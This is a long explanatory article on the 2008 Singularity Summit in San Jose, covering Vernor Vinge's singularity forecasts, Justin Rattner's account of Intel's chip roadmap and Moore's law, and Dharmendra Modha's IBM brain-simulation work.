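# The Singularity Summit 2008 in San Jose: Vernor Vinge, Intel and IBM on Machine Intelligence

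## The summit and Vernor Vinge's opening conversation

The Singularity Summit 2008 was a one-day conference about the prospect of machines more intelligent than people. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), held it at the Montgomery Theater in San Jose, California, on Saturday 25 October 2008. It was the third summit in a series that began at Stanford University in 2006 and ended in 2012. Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer and former professor of mathematics and computing, opened the day in conversation with a television reporter. Later speakers included Justin Rattner, Intel's chief technology officer, who discussed how to keep improving computer chips, and Dharmendra Modha of IBM, who discussed simulating a brain.

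The singularity is the point at which technology creates greater-than-human intelligence, after which the future becomes hard or impossible to predict. The mathematician John von Neumann had earlier used the word for accelerating progress in general, but Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, considered superhuman intelligence essential to it. Without that, he thought, people would get more technical riches than they could absorb. His argument for expecting a real break was about speed. Natural selection tests a new trait by whether the animals that have it survive. Humans can run such tests in their heads, thousands of times faster, and a mind that ran them faster still would leave humans about as far behind as humans left the other animals.

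Vinge saw four ways superhuman intelligence might arise. A computer might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent, or a large network and its users might do so together. A person and a computer might become so closely linked that the pair counts as superhuman. Finally, biologists might improve the human brain.

The argument that one such mind would lead to a series of ever better ones comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good, whom Vinge quoted. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at all such activities would design still better machines, in an "intelligence explosion". Many of the dates predicted in this field rely on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every 18 to 24 months. The inventor Ray Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns" is the broader claim that information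 technologies improve exponentially, and that when one technology reaches its limit a new one takes over. Kurzweil does not think this can go on forever. *Singularity Summit Coverage* (Notaro, 2009) reports that he conceded at the following year's summit that resources would eventually run out.

### The event

The organisers gave the day the theme "Opportunity, Risk, Leadership" and scheduled many short talks from nine to five. They also charged for admission, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Institute, expected complaints. In *Singularity Summit 2008* (2008), a post sharing the press release, Yudkowsky explained that the earlier summits had succeeded with the media but not at fundraising. According to a comment under the post, the Institute and its sponsors covered the entire $110,000 cost of the Stanford summit, and the 2007 summit cost more but brought in only $50,000 from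 tickets. For 2008, the Institute had donors who would add two dollars to every dollar of registration money. The first announcement named the donors as Peter Thiel, the investor who had co-founded the summits, and Brian Cartmell, but a correction withdrew only Cartmell's name for the time being.

The press release lists fifteen partners. Six had people on the programme: Thiel's fund Clarium Capital, Nova Spivack's web service Twine, KurzweilAI.net, the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, the X Prize Foundation and Ben Goertzel's AI company Novamente. Neither Intel nor IBM was a partner, although each sent a senior technologist to speak.

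Of the 21 speakers listed in the press release, 17 appear in the recordings on MIRI's *Singularity Summit* page. The other four are the roboticist Ruzena Bajcsy, Marvin Minsky (one of the founders of AI research), Thiel and Yudkowsky. Accounts by people who attended confirm all of the 17 except the AI researcher Eric Baum, whose talk is confirmed only by its recording. *The Singularity will go mainstream* (Wood, 2008), which contains notes from the next day and the author's replies to readers, mentions thirteen of them. *Singularity Summit 2008* (Modha, 2008) adds the physicist Neil Gershenfeld and the *IEEE Spectrum* editor Glenn Zorpette, and *Will machines outsmart man?* (Grossman, 2008), a report for the *Guardian*, adds Spivack. None of these accounts describes Bajcsy, Minsky, Thiel or Yudkowsky speaking, so those four very probably did not speak. Minsky's name was still used to promote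 the event in the Long Now Foundation's *Singularity Summit 02008* (2008), a notice that offered the foundation's members 15% off tickets.

About 500 people came. Klein (2008) gave the limit as 500 in *Singularity Summit 2008 (registration open)*, when registration opened in August. Afterwards, TechNewsWorld's *Technological Singularity* estimated the audience at 500, and The Daily Grail's *Singularity Summit 2008* (2008) reported a sell-out crowd of 500. Neither outlet describes a count, so both may have repeated the limit, but their figures make a much larger crowd unlikely. Larger figures come from other years. Bailey (2007) reported some 600 people at the San Francisco summit in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, and Myers (2009) reported more than 800 in New York in *Machine Intelligence*, an article for *Forbes*. MIRI's later claim that the summits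 regularly drew over 800 does not match the figures for 2007 or 2008.

The Daily Grail expected audio and video in December, but Modha (2009), in *Videos from Singularity Summit 2008*, announced on 13 February that the videos, including his own, were online. MIRI's page still links to audio files for fifteen items from 2008, including Vinge's conversation, but 2008 is the only year on that page without a transcript. A volunteer commenting on *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links*, an index on a discussion forum, promised to transcribe four of the 2008 talks, including Vinge's and Modha's, and reported in December 2011 that the work was done. MIRI's page links to none of these transcripts, so the written record of what Vinge said consists mostly of what audience members wrote down.

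### What Vinge told Pisani

Modha thought the opening conversation was the highlight of the day. In it, Vinge spoke with Bob Pisani, a reporter for the American financial news channel CNBC. The points that follow come from Wood's notes unless another source is named.

Vinge attributed progress toward the singularity to ordinary commerce. Hundreds of thousands of people around the world, he said, are bringing it closer by improving something in their own field, such as the interfaces between people and computers, most of them without knowing it. They have no shared vision or plan, but they keep going because each small improvement is profitable.

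The process Vinge described does not depend on a movement of enthusiasts, who can lose heart or funding. It continues as long as the next small step earns money. In his 1993 essay, he made the point more harshly, arguing that the economic, military and even artistic advantage of each advance in automation is too great to forgo, so a government that forbids one merely ensures that somebody else gets it first. Neither version establishes where the process leads. If every step earns money, there will be a next step, but the steps could produce excellent office software rather than a mind greater than human.

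Vinge's reply to this comes from the essay, not the stage. He counted every improvement in people's ability to get information and pass it on as already a gain in intelligence. He called this route intelligence amplification and thought it very likely easier than building a mind from nothing, because in humans the hardest development problems have already been solved. Even in 1993, he wrote, a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get the top score on any written intelligence test. Grossman recorded an example from Pisani's own work, where having Google in front of him made him sound remarkably clever to viewers who phoned in. If we measure the person and the machine together, small commercial steps do accumulate, and the dispute is then about how far they can go while the human stays the same.

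Pisani then asked when the singularity would happen. Vinge said he was sticking with the forecast he had made many years before, that it would happen by 2030, "barring major human disasters".

He was less confident about forecasting in general. "Classic trendline analysis is seriously doomed," he said, because fast-improving technology makes the future so hard to predict. Planners should work with scenarios instead, several different and internally consistent stories about what might happen, and forecasters should read more science fiction, where writers develop such stories at length. (Wood was halfway through Vinge's own *Rainbows End*, a novel that takes place in 2025.)

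This sits awkwardly with Vinge's own date for the singularity, which he based in 1993 on a trend line, the steady growth of computer hardware. The two methods can be reconciled if they are used for different questions. A planner might use a long, smooth hardware curve to estimate roughly when machines will have a given amount of computing power, but would learn next to nothing from it about what people, firms or the machines will then do with that power. Scenarios are for the second question. If nobody can understand what comes after the singularity, though, scenarios can only help with the years before it, and Vinge seems to have accepted this. In his notes for a 2010 talk, he asked whether anyone knew more about the world afterwards and answered "no", but answered "maybe yes" about the run-up.

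Vinge also passed on an objection to the word "singularity" from the robotics pioneer Hans Moravec, who had told him that "it's not a singularity if you are riding the curve" and that he meant to be one of the riders. Vinge had told the story in more detail that spring, in an interview that the technologist David Orban later published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024). The exchange dates from 1982, when Vinge used the term on a panel at an AI conference at Carnegie Mellon University. Moravec agreed with everything except the name. He held that the change will be smooth and perfectly clear to anyone who takes part in it, and unintelligible only to those who stay behind. The wording differs between the two tellings, and both are Vinge's recollection.

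Vinge largely accepted Moravec's point, which makes unpredictability relative to the observer. He told Orban that his claims about an unintelligible future might be moot if people become smarter on the way there. But he did not share the comfort others took from this. In his 1993 essay he had worried that amplifying individual people "creates a rather sinister elite", and suggested that a mind built from scratch might be kinder than one with millions of years of violent competition behind it. The future might therefore be intelligible to the amplified people and still be very bad for everyone else.

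In its account of the morning, an attendee's blog post, *Singularity Summit* (2008), credits Vinge with a more practical replacement for the Turing test. In the Turing test, a machine tries to pass for a person in written conversation. The post calls the replacement the "Vinge Test" but does not explain it in words.

### Where the date came from

In 1993, Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He gave specific years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising results within thirty years for thirty years. The version in the press was stronger. Grossman wrote that Vinge "has always put the date at 2030", though 2030 was only the end of his range. Wood heard "by 2030" in San Jose, which is closer to the original but predicts the event outright, whereas Vinge had said only that he would be surprised if it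 came later.

The essay also shows how much the window depended on one uncertain number, the computing power of a brain. Vinge described a workshop held by the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines in August 1992, where participants disagreed about this number. Some thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of a human brain. Most accepted Moravec's estimate that machines would match the brain's hardware in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032, which is very nearly Vinge's window. Others suspected that single neurons do far more computing than generally believed, and that the machines of 1992 might therefore fall short by a factor of ten billion.

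A factor of a thousand is about ten doublings. If computing power doubled every 18 to 24 months, as transistor counts do under Moore's law, the gap would close in roughly 15 to 20 years, between 2007 and 2012. A factor of ten billion is about 33 doublings, which would take roughly 50 to 66 years and close the gap between 2042 and 2058. The forecast of 2030 therefore depends on neurons being fairly simple devices. Vinge also expected many false starts in developing the software, so he thought self-aware machines would arrive only after computers had become substantially more powerful than brains.

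Vinge's writings allow for more ways the singularity might not happen than Grossman's report does, in which Vinge could imagine only a catastrophe stopping it. In 1993 he described a future in which the doubters are right, either because neurons are too complex or because the philosophical arguments against machine minds hold. Engineers would then fail to automate the design of better hardware, performance curves would start to level off in the early 2000s, and nothing would ever "wake up". He also discussed futures with and without a singularity in a talk that IEET's *Vinge* (2007), a notice from a technology-ethics institute, dates to 15 February 2007. Brand's *Vernor Vinge*, the host's summary of that talk, says he opened by calling a singularity within the next few decades still the most likely outcome. That weaker claim is probably a better guide to what he thought than Grossman's report.

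### How fast it might go

How long the transition would last once it began is a separate question. Vinge called the extreme case a hard takeoff, a singularity that unfolds in hours or days instead of years. Wood's notes from San Jose don't cover this, so Vinge's views here come from his interview with Orban on 31 March 2008, seven months before the summit.

There he imagined the whole change taking "about a hundred hours or so". He called the prospect very scary, said he was certainly not advocating it, and acknowledged that most of his friends who discussed the singularity thought it terribly unlikely. He still took it seriously for two reasons. One was the rise of humans among the animals. Stone Age people learned new ways to hunt far faster than their prey could evolve to respond, and something smarter than people might have a similar speed advantage over them. The other was the Slammer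 worm, a malicious program that, as Vinge remembered it, had reached nearly all vulnerable machines worldwide within about twenty minutes. He suggested that a superhuman intelligence that arose on a network might build itself up in an afternoon.

The worm is the weaker of these two arguments. Slammer made identical copies of itself, so its speed shows only how quickly finished software can spread. In a hard takeoff, each new version must be better than the last, and the improvement must also take minutes or hours. If a better design requires new chips or long experiments, each improvement will take at least as long as that work. The comparison with early humans does concern problem-solving, but Vinge himself said it was only an analogy, and it gives no figure for the speed-up. The idea of rapid self-improvement was in circulation among people at the summit. Zorpette, who moderated a discussion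 there, had written in IEEE Spectrum's *The Singularity* (2008) that believers expect one generation of machines to produce the next in weeks or days.

Vinge's 2030 forecast for the singularity did not depend on whether it would take an afternoon or ten years to unfold.

### The forecast after 2008

*The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010), his notes for a talk to an AI conference on 15 July, kept his earlier date range of 2005 to 2030 for the singularity. Vinge wrote that friends were asking him whether things were on track, and he answered that the singularity was still "the most likely non-catastrophic outcome" for the relatively near future. He also repeated his remark from San Jose that hundreds of thousands of researchers are part of the enterprise, many of them without knowing it.

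Vinge's list of routes to the singularity had changed a little. It still included AI, intelligence amplification and networks of people and computers. Biology no longer had its own entry, and Vinge had added "Digital Gaia", in which tiny networked sensors and processors spread through everything people make and through people themselves. He now said that he seemed to be watching "not a trend, but an avalanche", and he offered the number of routes as one of the strongest arguments for expecting the singularity.

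That argument holds only to the extent that the routes can fail independently. Seventeen years earlier, Vinge had noted that three of his four depended on better computer hardware, and Digital Gaia clearly does too. If hardware stalled, so would most of the list. The variety does help with other obstacles. For example, a failure to write intelligent software would not by itself stop people from getting cleverer with the machines they already had.

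Vinge died in 2024. As of December 2026, his window opened 21 years ago and closes in four years. The date alone won't be enough to judge whether he was right, because he described the event differently at different times. The 1993 essay describes "greater-than-human intelligence" but does not specify at what. The 2010 notes describe creatures "who surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension", a far stricter standard. A machine that outdid every living mathematician but wrote poor novels would meet only the first standard, and only on some readings.

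## Intel's case: Justin Rattner on keeping chips improving

Vinge's date for the singularity assumed that computer hardware would keep improving for decades. Justin Rattner, who ran Intel's research labs, was the speaker best placed to judge that assumption. The organisers advertised him based on a speech he had given two months earlier, and their publicity made him sound more certain about the singularity than he was.

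### The August keynote and the year 2050

Rattner gave that speech at the Intel Developer Forum in San Francisco on 21 August 2008. Intel was forty years old, so he proposed to look forty years ahead. According to Intel's transcript, he introduced this as a future in which "many people think that machine intelligence will surpass human intelligence", then played a video of Ray Kurzweil. He gave no date of his own for the singularity beyond saying that it "might be only a few decades away".

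Intel (2008) titled its press release "Intel CTO Says Gap between Humans, Machines Will Close by 2050". In the text of the release, Rattner says only that "there is speculation" that machines could overtake humans in their ability to reason, and that sentence is missing from the transcript.

Rattner's claim became stronger as other people repeated it. TechCentral.ie's *Intel predicts AI within forty years* (2008) changed his line about "many people" to a promise that "machines from Intel will surpass human intelligence". The Singularity Institute's press release, in *Singularity Summit 2008*, said Rattner had explained why he thinks the gap will close by 2050, but the quotation it gave as support was his sentence about what many people think. The following year, the Computer History Museum's advertisement for a talk by Rattner replaced "there is speculation" with "Rattner believes".

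Still, Rattner took the singularity seriously. In July he had told Computerworld that the lines between human and machine intelligence might begin to blur as early as 2012, and he ended the keynote by describing steady progress toward Kurzweil's singularity. He told the BBC's reporter, Shiels, in *The dawn of intelligent machines*, that the two kinds of intelligence would very probably "come much closer together" within forty years. That forecast could come true just through people using machines more intimately. For example, he demonstrated a headset that let a player move objects in a game by thinking about it, which doesn't require a machine that reasons better than a person.

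A year later Rattner was even more cautious. In a Network World interview from September 2009, copied in *Intel CTO* (2010), he said he had "tried to sidestep the question of when". He called it "not inconceivable" that machines would match human intelligence at some point, "assuming all kinds of advances and breakthroughs". The columnist Michael Malone, in ABC News' *Exit Brain, Enter Computer* (2009), thought Rattner had hedged this about six different ways. The year 2050 is better treated as Intel's publicity than as Rattner's forecast.

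### Why Moore's law "ended last year"

Rattner called his summit talk "Countdown to Singularity: accelerating the pace of technological innovation at Intel". He discussed whether Moore's law could keep up with Kurzweil's graphs. Grossman recorded him saying, "In some sense - silicon gate CMOS - Moore's law ended last year."

CMOS (complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor) is the standard technology for making chips, and its basic part is a transistor that works as a switch. A voltage on an electrode called the gate draws electric charge into a channel beneath it, allowing current to flow. A thin insulating layer separates the gate from the channel. For about forty years, that layer was made of silicon dioxide and the gate was made of silicon.

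How strongly the gate controls the channel depends on its capacitance per unit area, C = kε₀/t, where t is the thickness of the insulator, ε₀ is a physical constant, and k measures how strongly the insulating material responds to an electric field. Smaller transistors need more capacitance per unit area. Since k is fixed for silicon dioxide, engineers kept reducing t. According to Machine Design's *Plugging leaky nanocircuits*, Intel's layer was down to 1.2 nanometres, roughly five atomic layers, by the chip generation before the change.

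Electrons can cross a barrier this thin by quantum tunnelling, even without the energy to get over it. The leaking current wastes power and heats the chip, and it rises steeply as the barrier gets thinner.

Intel raised k instead. Physics Today's *Semiconductor industry switches to hafnium-based transistors* reports an outside estimate that the new insulator, probably a form of hafnium oxide, had a k six to eight times that of silicon dioxide. By the formula, a sixfold increase in k gives the gate the same control over the channel with a layer six times as thick, about 7 nanometres. Intel made its layer only slightly thicker than the old one, so the gate controlled the channel more strongly, and leakage still fell more than tenfold. The hafnium material did not work well with a silicon gate, so Intel switched to a metal one.

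*The High-k Solution* (Bohr, Chau and colleagues, 2007), written by the Intel engineers responsible, describes this as the first big redesign of CMOS transistors since the late 1960s. In November 2007, Intel announced the first processors that used it in *Sixteen Eco-Friendly, Faster and 'Cooler' Chips*. Rattner's remark was literally true, because Intel's most advanced transistors no longer had silicon gates.

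Mark Bohr, one of those engineers, seemed to draw the opposite conclusion, telling Physics Today that the new transistor was evidence that Moore's law had not stalled. Rattner reconciled the two views in a 2013 conversation, summarised in the IT History Society's *Highlights of Intel's Justin Rattner at CHM*. He said the law has already ended if it refers to one particular technology, but will last for many decades if it is independent of the underlying technology.

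Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns depends on the second version, and the events of 2007 are fairly weak evidence for it. The hafnium transistor was still a CMOS switch that moved charge through a silicon channel. Intel had shown that it could repair a technology close to its limit, but not that a different technology would be ready when repairs stopped working. Mike Garner, who managed Intel's research on new materials, said at the August keynote that beyond CMOS, "we're like back in the 1940s trying to invent the new transistor".

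### The route to 2020 and beyond

Wood got the impression from the summit talk that a series of breakthroughs would probably keep Moore's law going until at least 2020, and that Intel had ideas for extending it further. The details are in the August keynote. Intel already had memory chips at 32 nanometres, the generation after the hafnium one. The next step might be the "tri-gate" transistor, which rises above the surface of the chip and leaks less current, followed by channels made from compounds of elements such as gallium, indium and arsenic, which let electrons move faster. For the more distant future, Garner mentioned devices that store information in an electron's spin, a magnetic property, instead of its charge.

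Grossman's report mentions photonics alongside spin as something Intel was considering for the years after 2020, but photonics solves a different problem. It can keep fast processors supplied with data, but it doesn't put more transistors on them. Photonics replaces wires with light because pushing electrons through a wire faster takes more energy and produces more heat, while light travels through glass or silicon with little loss. A researcher at the keynote showed a laser on a silicon chip and described combining 25 of them, each at its own wavelength and carrying 40 gigabits a second, into a link that carries a trillion bits a second.

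Rattner's slides also covered converting the last analogue parts of a radio to digital, Wood recalled in a reply to a reader. Rattner considered this necessary for reaching 7 trillion radios, or a thousand for each person on Earth. Analogue circuits do not benefit from Moore's law, as he explained in 2013, whereas digital radios improve as processors do.

At the keynote, the Berkeley engineer Jan Rabaey had predicted that in about ten years there would be a thousand radios per person, hidden in everyday objects. He acknowledged that there was too little spectrum and energy for them, and too many incompatible standards. He proposed radios that search for unused frequencies and radios that relay each other's messages. Intel's digital radio was still not a commercial product in 2013, and by 2018 there were nowhere near a thousand radios per person.

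Another Intel researcher, Jason Campbell, made a bolder forecast about "catoms", tiny robots that would cling together by the million to form objects that change shape. On stage he said his estimate had dropped from 50 years to "a couple more years". In an interview for Computerworld's *Intel sees future with shape-shifting robots, wireless power*, he said it was closer to ten years. Eighteen years later, the shape-shifting phone he described is still not on sale.

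Even if everything on Intel's chip roadmap had worked, it would have covered only part of the time to 2050. Rattner had told ITBusiness.ca in an earlier interview that Intel can never see more than about ten years ahead, and that it expects to see another ten once those have passed. That is a reasonable way to run a chip company, given its history, but it means Intel had research ideas and no plan for about thirty years of a "countdown" to an event around 2050.

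### A thousand times more powerful

The Daily Grail's *Singularity Summit 2008*, repeating the website Singularity Hub, gives the most specific number from the talk. Intel had a solid roadmap for at least another ten years of Moore's law, it reports, after which computers would be at least 1,000 times more powerful. Moore's law on its own does not produce that number:

| Time to double | Doublings in ten years | Growth in ten years |
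|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 10 | 1,024 times |
| 18 months | 6.7 | about 100 times |
| 24 months | 5 | 32 times |
| 36 months | 3.3 | about 10 times |

A factor of 1,000 needs a doubling every year. Gordon Moore, Intel's co-founder, described that rate in 1965 but later revised it to a doubling every two years. The attendee may have misheard, or Rattner may have been talking about supercomputers, which improve faster than single chips because their builders also add more chips. In the 2009 interview he discussed a 1,000-fold increase in supercomputer speed, from a petaflop (a thousand trillion calculations a second), which the first machines had reached in 2008, to an exaflop. He expected the first exaflop machines in the second half of the 2010s if governments paid for them. But with 2009 technology, one would have needed a 500-megawatt nuclear power station, and he admitted that "we just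 don't know how to get there".

Engineers passed an exaflop in 2022, a little late, with Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. It used about 21 megawatts, within the "tens of megawatts" that Rattner had considered practical. The thousandfold increase took 14 years. Most of Frontier's speed came from graphics processors, which do many simple calculations at once.

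Single processor cores improved far less. According to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia's article on Moore's law, the performance of a single core rose 52% a year from 1986 to 2003, 23% a year until 2011, and only 7% a year until 2018. At those last two rates, a core in 2018 was about three times as fast as one in 2008. Even at 52% a year, a core would have become only about 66 times as fast in a decade.

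### Transistors after 2008

Transistor counts did better than the speed of a core. The tri-gate transistor, the next step on Rattner's roadmap, reached production in 2012. Intel then began to fall behind, and by 2017 investors were penalising it for failing to shrink its transistors every other year, according to Fortune's *Intel Keeps Insisting Moore's Law Isn't Dead* (2017). A panel of experts in *Moore's Law's End Reboots Industry* (Merritt, 2017) said that the industry had kept up a doubling every 18 months for 25 years before slowing to one every two to three years.

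In late 2023 Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, said the pace of Moore's Law had slowed to a doubling about every three years, according to EMSNow's *Intel’s CEO says Moore’s Law is slowing to a three-year cadence*. He also said that the largest chip package held around 100 billion transistors. Intel had fitted 820 million on a chip in late 2007, so the count had grown about 120-fold in 16 years, doubling roughly every 28 months. This somewhat overstates the growth, because it compares an ordinary processor with the largest package in the industry.

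Gelsinger still hoped for a trillion transistors in a package by 2030, a tenfold increase. At one doubling every three years, the count would grow only about fivefold by then, so the rest would have to come from stacking chips or putting more of them in each package. His other methods were better transistors, a new way of delivering power and further shrinking, but not spin. William Holt, who ran Intel's manufacturing, discussed spin and other successors to CMOS in Design & Reuse's *Moore's Law Goes Post-CMOS*, but declined to say which the industry would use or when.

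Whether Rattner was right about 2020 depends on what counts as Moore's law continuing. Transistor counts were still growing in 2020, but no longer on the two-year schedule Intel had targeted.

### From transistors to intelligence

Rattner told the summit that "the arc of Moore's law brings the singularity ever closer." This is true only if extra transistors produce more useful computing. Single cores had nearly stopped getting faster, so designers used the extra transistors to put more cores on a chip. In December 2009 Intel showed a processor with 48 cores. But a program benefits from more cores only if its work can be divided into parts that run at the same time.

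A superhuman machine would also need the right software, but neither Wood nor Grossman records Rattner saying anything about it. In August, *Anticipating the singularity* (Wood, 2008) had called software arguably the biggest unknown. Wood pointed out that programs tend to slow down faster than hardware speeds up, and that Neanderthals had larger brains than ours, probably wired differently.

Wood also cited a calculation about factoring a 75-digit number, made by Geordie Rose of the quantum-computing company D-Wave and publicised by Yudkowsky. IBM's Blue Gene/L supercomputer of 2007 would take ten years with the best method of 1977, while an Apple II home computer of 1977 would take three years with the best method of 2007. On this problem, thirty years of better mathematics increased speed about 3.3 times as much as thirty years of better hardware, even counting the step from a home computer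 to a supercomputer.

The factoring example suggests that a prediction of the singularity based on hardware trends could be wrong in either direction. A better algorithm could bring the singularity forward by decades, and without one the extra hardware might achieve very little. Factoring is also an unusually favourable case, because mathematicians already had a correct method in 1977 and needed only a faster one, whereas in 2008 nobody had even a slow method for general intelligence.

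Malone went further in 2009. He wrote that computers had become millions of times more powerful and their software more sophisticated, but that they were no more intelligent than the first ones. But his test was whether a machine was "awake and aware", and a machine might solve hard problems without being either. Rattner's claim that year was narrower and easier to check. He said machines would show more human-like intelligence in a growing number of areas, "particularly in the perceptual tasks". When he presented the 48-core processor, he said that such computing power would lead to machines that "see and hear and probably speak". HPCwire's *Researchers Rethink Approaches to Computer Vision* (2009) replied that this also required imitating how the brain processes what it senses, which had been much harder than delivering computing power.

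Machines now do all three. Developers achieved this with programs that learn from huge numbers of examples, running them mostly on graphics processors and similar parallel chips rather than the general-purpose processors Rattner was presenting. This kind of learning divides easily into parts, so developers can speed it up by buying more chips, even when the chips themselves have hardly improved.

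## IBM's case: Dharmendra Modha on simulating a brain

More transistors produce intelligence only with the right software, and Dharmendra Modha hoped to learn from the brain what that software should do. He led the cognitive computing group at IBM's Almaden research centre in San Jose. According to Wood, Modha told the summit why he expected his lab to be able to simulate an entire human brain at full speed by 2018.

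### The aim and the three trends

Grossman reported that Modha was on a "quest" to "understand and build a brain as cheaply and quickly as possible". According to a *Financial Times* article that Modha (2008) copied into *Archives for 2008* shortly before the summit, he wanted to discover how the brain works, not how the mind works. The mind was still his eventual goal because he thought it arises from the brain. A year later, he described his field as an attempt to "engineer the mind by reverse engineering the brain".

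Modha based his forecast on "three hard disruptive trends", which Wood listed as neuroscience maturing, supercomputing meeting the brain, and nanotechnology meeting the brain. *IBM to Build "Thinking" Computers Modeled on the Brain* (Bai, 2008) gives a fuller version from the following month, when Modha called the combination a "perfect storm". Neuroscientists had discovered the biological processes behind simple brain functions. Supercomputers had grown large enough to match the brain's complexity. Nanotechnology had made it possible to imagine artificial synapses, the junctions through which neurons pass signals.

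Neuroscience would supply the parts and the rules for connecting them, supercomputers would test whether the result worked, and nanotechnology would turn a good design into a small chip that used little power. The plan needed all three, so a delay in any one could hold it up.

### How the simulator works

A neuron collects signals through its synapses. When it has received enough, it fires, which means that it sends a brief pulse to the neurons it connects to. IBM's simulator, C2, imitates this in three steps, which Modha (2007) set out in *FAQs and Summary*:

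1. At every time step, typically a millisecond, C2 updates the state of every neuron.
2. When a neuron fires, C2 creates an event for each of its synapses, both those that carry its signal onward and those that bring signals in.
3. Each synapse that receives an event updates its own state and, if necessary, the state of the neuron it feeds.

The synapses learn by a rule called spike-timing-dependent plasticity. Roughly, a synapse gets stronger if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and weaker if it fires just after.

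C2 avoids most of its potential computation by updating a synapse only when one of the two neurons it connects fires. The rat-scale model had 55 million neurons and 442 billion synapses, or about 8,000 synapses per neuron. Updating every synapse every millisecond would take 442 trillion updates for each second of simulated time. If each neuron fires once a second on average, each synapse needs an average of two updates per second, for a total of about 0.9 trillion, 500 times fewer. Synapses still account for most of the memory, computing and communication.

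The model ran on a Blue Gene/L supercomputer with 32,768 processors and 8 terabytes of memory. C2 took nine seconds to simulate one second for every hertz of the neurons' average firing rate. The "one tenth of real-time speed" in Wood's notes therefore holds only if neurons fire about once a second. If they fired five times a second, simulating one second would take 45 seconds.

### A rat's cortex in size only

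IBM's model covered only the cortex, the brain's outer layer, though Wood wrote that IBM had simulated "an entire rat brain". A year earlier, Modha had answered the question "Is it a Rat Brain?" with "No". The model treated each neuron as a single point without branches, and its equations imitated neurons' behaviour without modelling the biology that produces it. Modha called any simulation a kind of "cartoon" and said that biophysical realism was not the aim.

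IBM had also connected the neurons at random, with four excitatory neurons for every inhibitory one, and this is a bigger problem for the forecast than the simple neurons. Modha told the summit that "an individual human being is stored in the strength of the synapses", as Grossman recorded. If so, a model with the right number of synapses and arbitrary connections has room for a mind but doesn't contain one. (The science writer John Horgan asked a further question at the summit, whether the code behind human reasoning would run on other hardware at all.)

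Some press coverage omitted these distinctions. Bai wrote that, according to Modha, scientists had already built computers that "rival the mental abilities of rats".

### Scaling up to a human cortex

Modha estimated what a human-scale model would need by multiplying the rat-scale model's requirements by 400, because a human cortex has about 22 billion neurons, 400 times as many as that model. The required computing speed would rise from the Blue Gene/L's 92 teraflops (92 trillion calculations a second) to 36.8 petaflops, and memory would grow from 8 terabytes to 3.2 petabytes.

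These figures assume the same simple neurons and the same speed as the rat-scale run. Running at full speed with neurons firing once a second would require a computer about nine times faster still, at around 330 petaflops, if C2 used the additional processors equally well.

Modha's figure for communication does not follow from his inputs. He assumed 8,000 synapses per neuron, one firing per second and 66 bytes per message, and concluded that the machine would have to move about 2 PB a second. But 22 billion neurons × 8,000 synapses × 66 bytes is about 11.6 PB a second, nearly six times as much. C2 bundled messages together, which might explain the difference, but Modha did not give that as the reason.

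### Testing the 2018 forecast

Modha gave the date of 2018 more than once. The blog post *Human brain simulations by 2018* (2009) quotes a March 2009 news article in which he predicted that computers would be able to simulate the workings of the human brain by then. By November he had moved the date to 2019 and was more careful, writing in *Archives for 2009* (Modha, 2009) that a near real-time human-scale simulation "may become possible" in 2019 with 4 PB of memory and a computer capable of an exaflop, or 1,000 petaflops.

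The new estimate came from a larger run, in which IBM used a 0.5-petaflop machine to simulate a model 4.5% the size of the human cortex at 1/83 of real-time speed. Scaling that up gives 0.5 ÷ 0.045 × 83, or about 920 petaflops. This is nearly three times the estimate from the rat-scale run, probably because the new model used more detailed biology and time steps one-tenth as long.

Summit, the fastest supercomputer of 2018, had a peak speed of about 200 petaflops, 60% of the lower estimate and a fifth of the higher one. Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker that published a report on the brain's computing power, puts the later Japanese machine Fugaku at about 400 petaflops. Frontier passed an exaflop in 2022. Modha was only a few years too optimistic if judged on computing speed alone.

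Electricity was less of an obstacle than IBM had expected. According to the blog post *IBM's brain simulator* (2009), the company projected that a real-time human-scale simulation in 2019 would need its own nuclear power station. The Frontier supercomputer needed only a small fraction of a typical nuclear plant's output.

Neuroscience was much further behind. Modha conceded in 2009 that it could not yet provide "a recipe of how to wire up a cognitive system", and it still could not in 2018. A later report, quoted by technology forum commenter throwup238, describes a detailed 3D map of about a cubic millimetre of human brain tissue, a millionth of the brain. It contains roughly 57,000 cells and 150 million synapses. Researchers in 2018 could have simulated as many simplified neurons as a human brain has on a supercomputer, but they could not have copied a human brain without a similarly detailed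 map of the whole organ.

### The cat-scale dispute

IBM won money for the next stage less than four weeks after the summit, when DARPA, the US military's research agency, awarded IBM and its partners $4.9 million for the first phase of a programme called SyNAPSE. IBM's release, *IBM Seeks to Build the Computer of the Future Based on Insights* (2008), describes nine months of work with five universities on tiny synapse-like devices and on the brain's basic circuits. The long-term goal was to build compact computers that "approach mammalian-scale intelligence".

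In November 2009, the team announced a simulation larger than a cat's cortex. The biggest version had 1.62 billion neurons and 8.61 trillion synapses, and ran on Dawn, a supercomputer with 147,456 processors. This time, Modha and his colleagues based much of the wiring on statistics from a study of the cat's cortex instead of connecting neurons simply at random. They also added the thalamus, which relays signals to and from the cortex. When they stimulated the model, activity spread through it in a pattern "remarkably similar" to recordings from real brains. This similarity is evidence about how activity moves, but it doesn't show what the model could do. In a film of the simulation, the researchers fed it the IBM logo, and Modha warned viewers that the model was not learning it.

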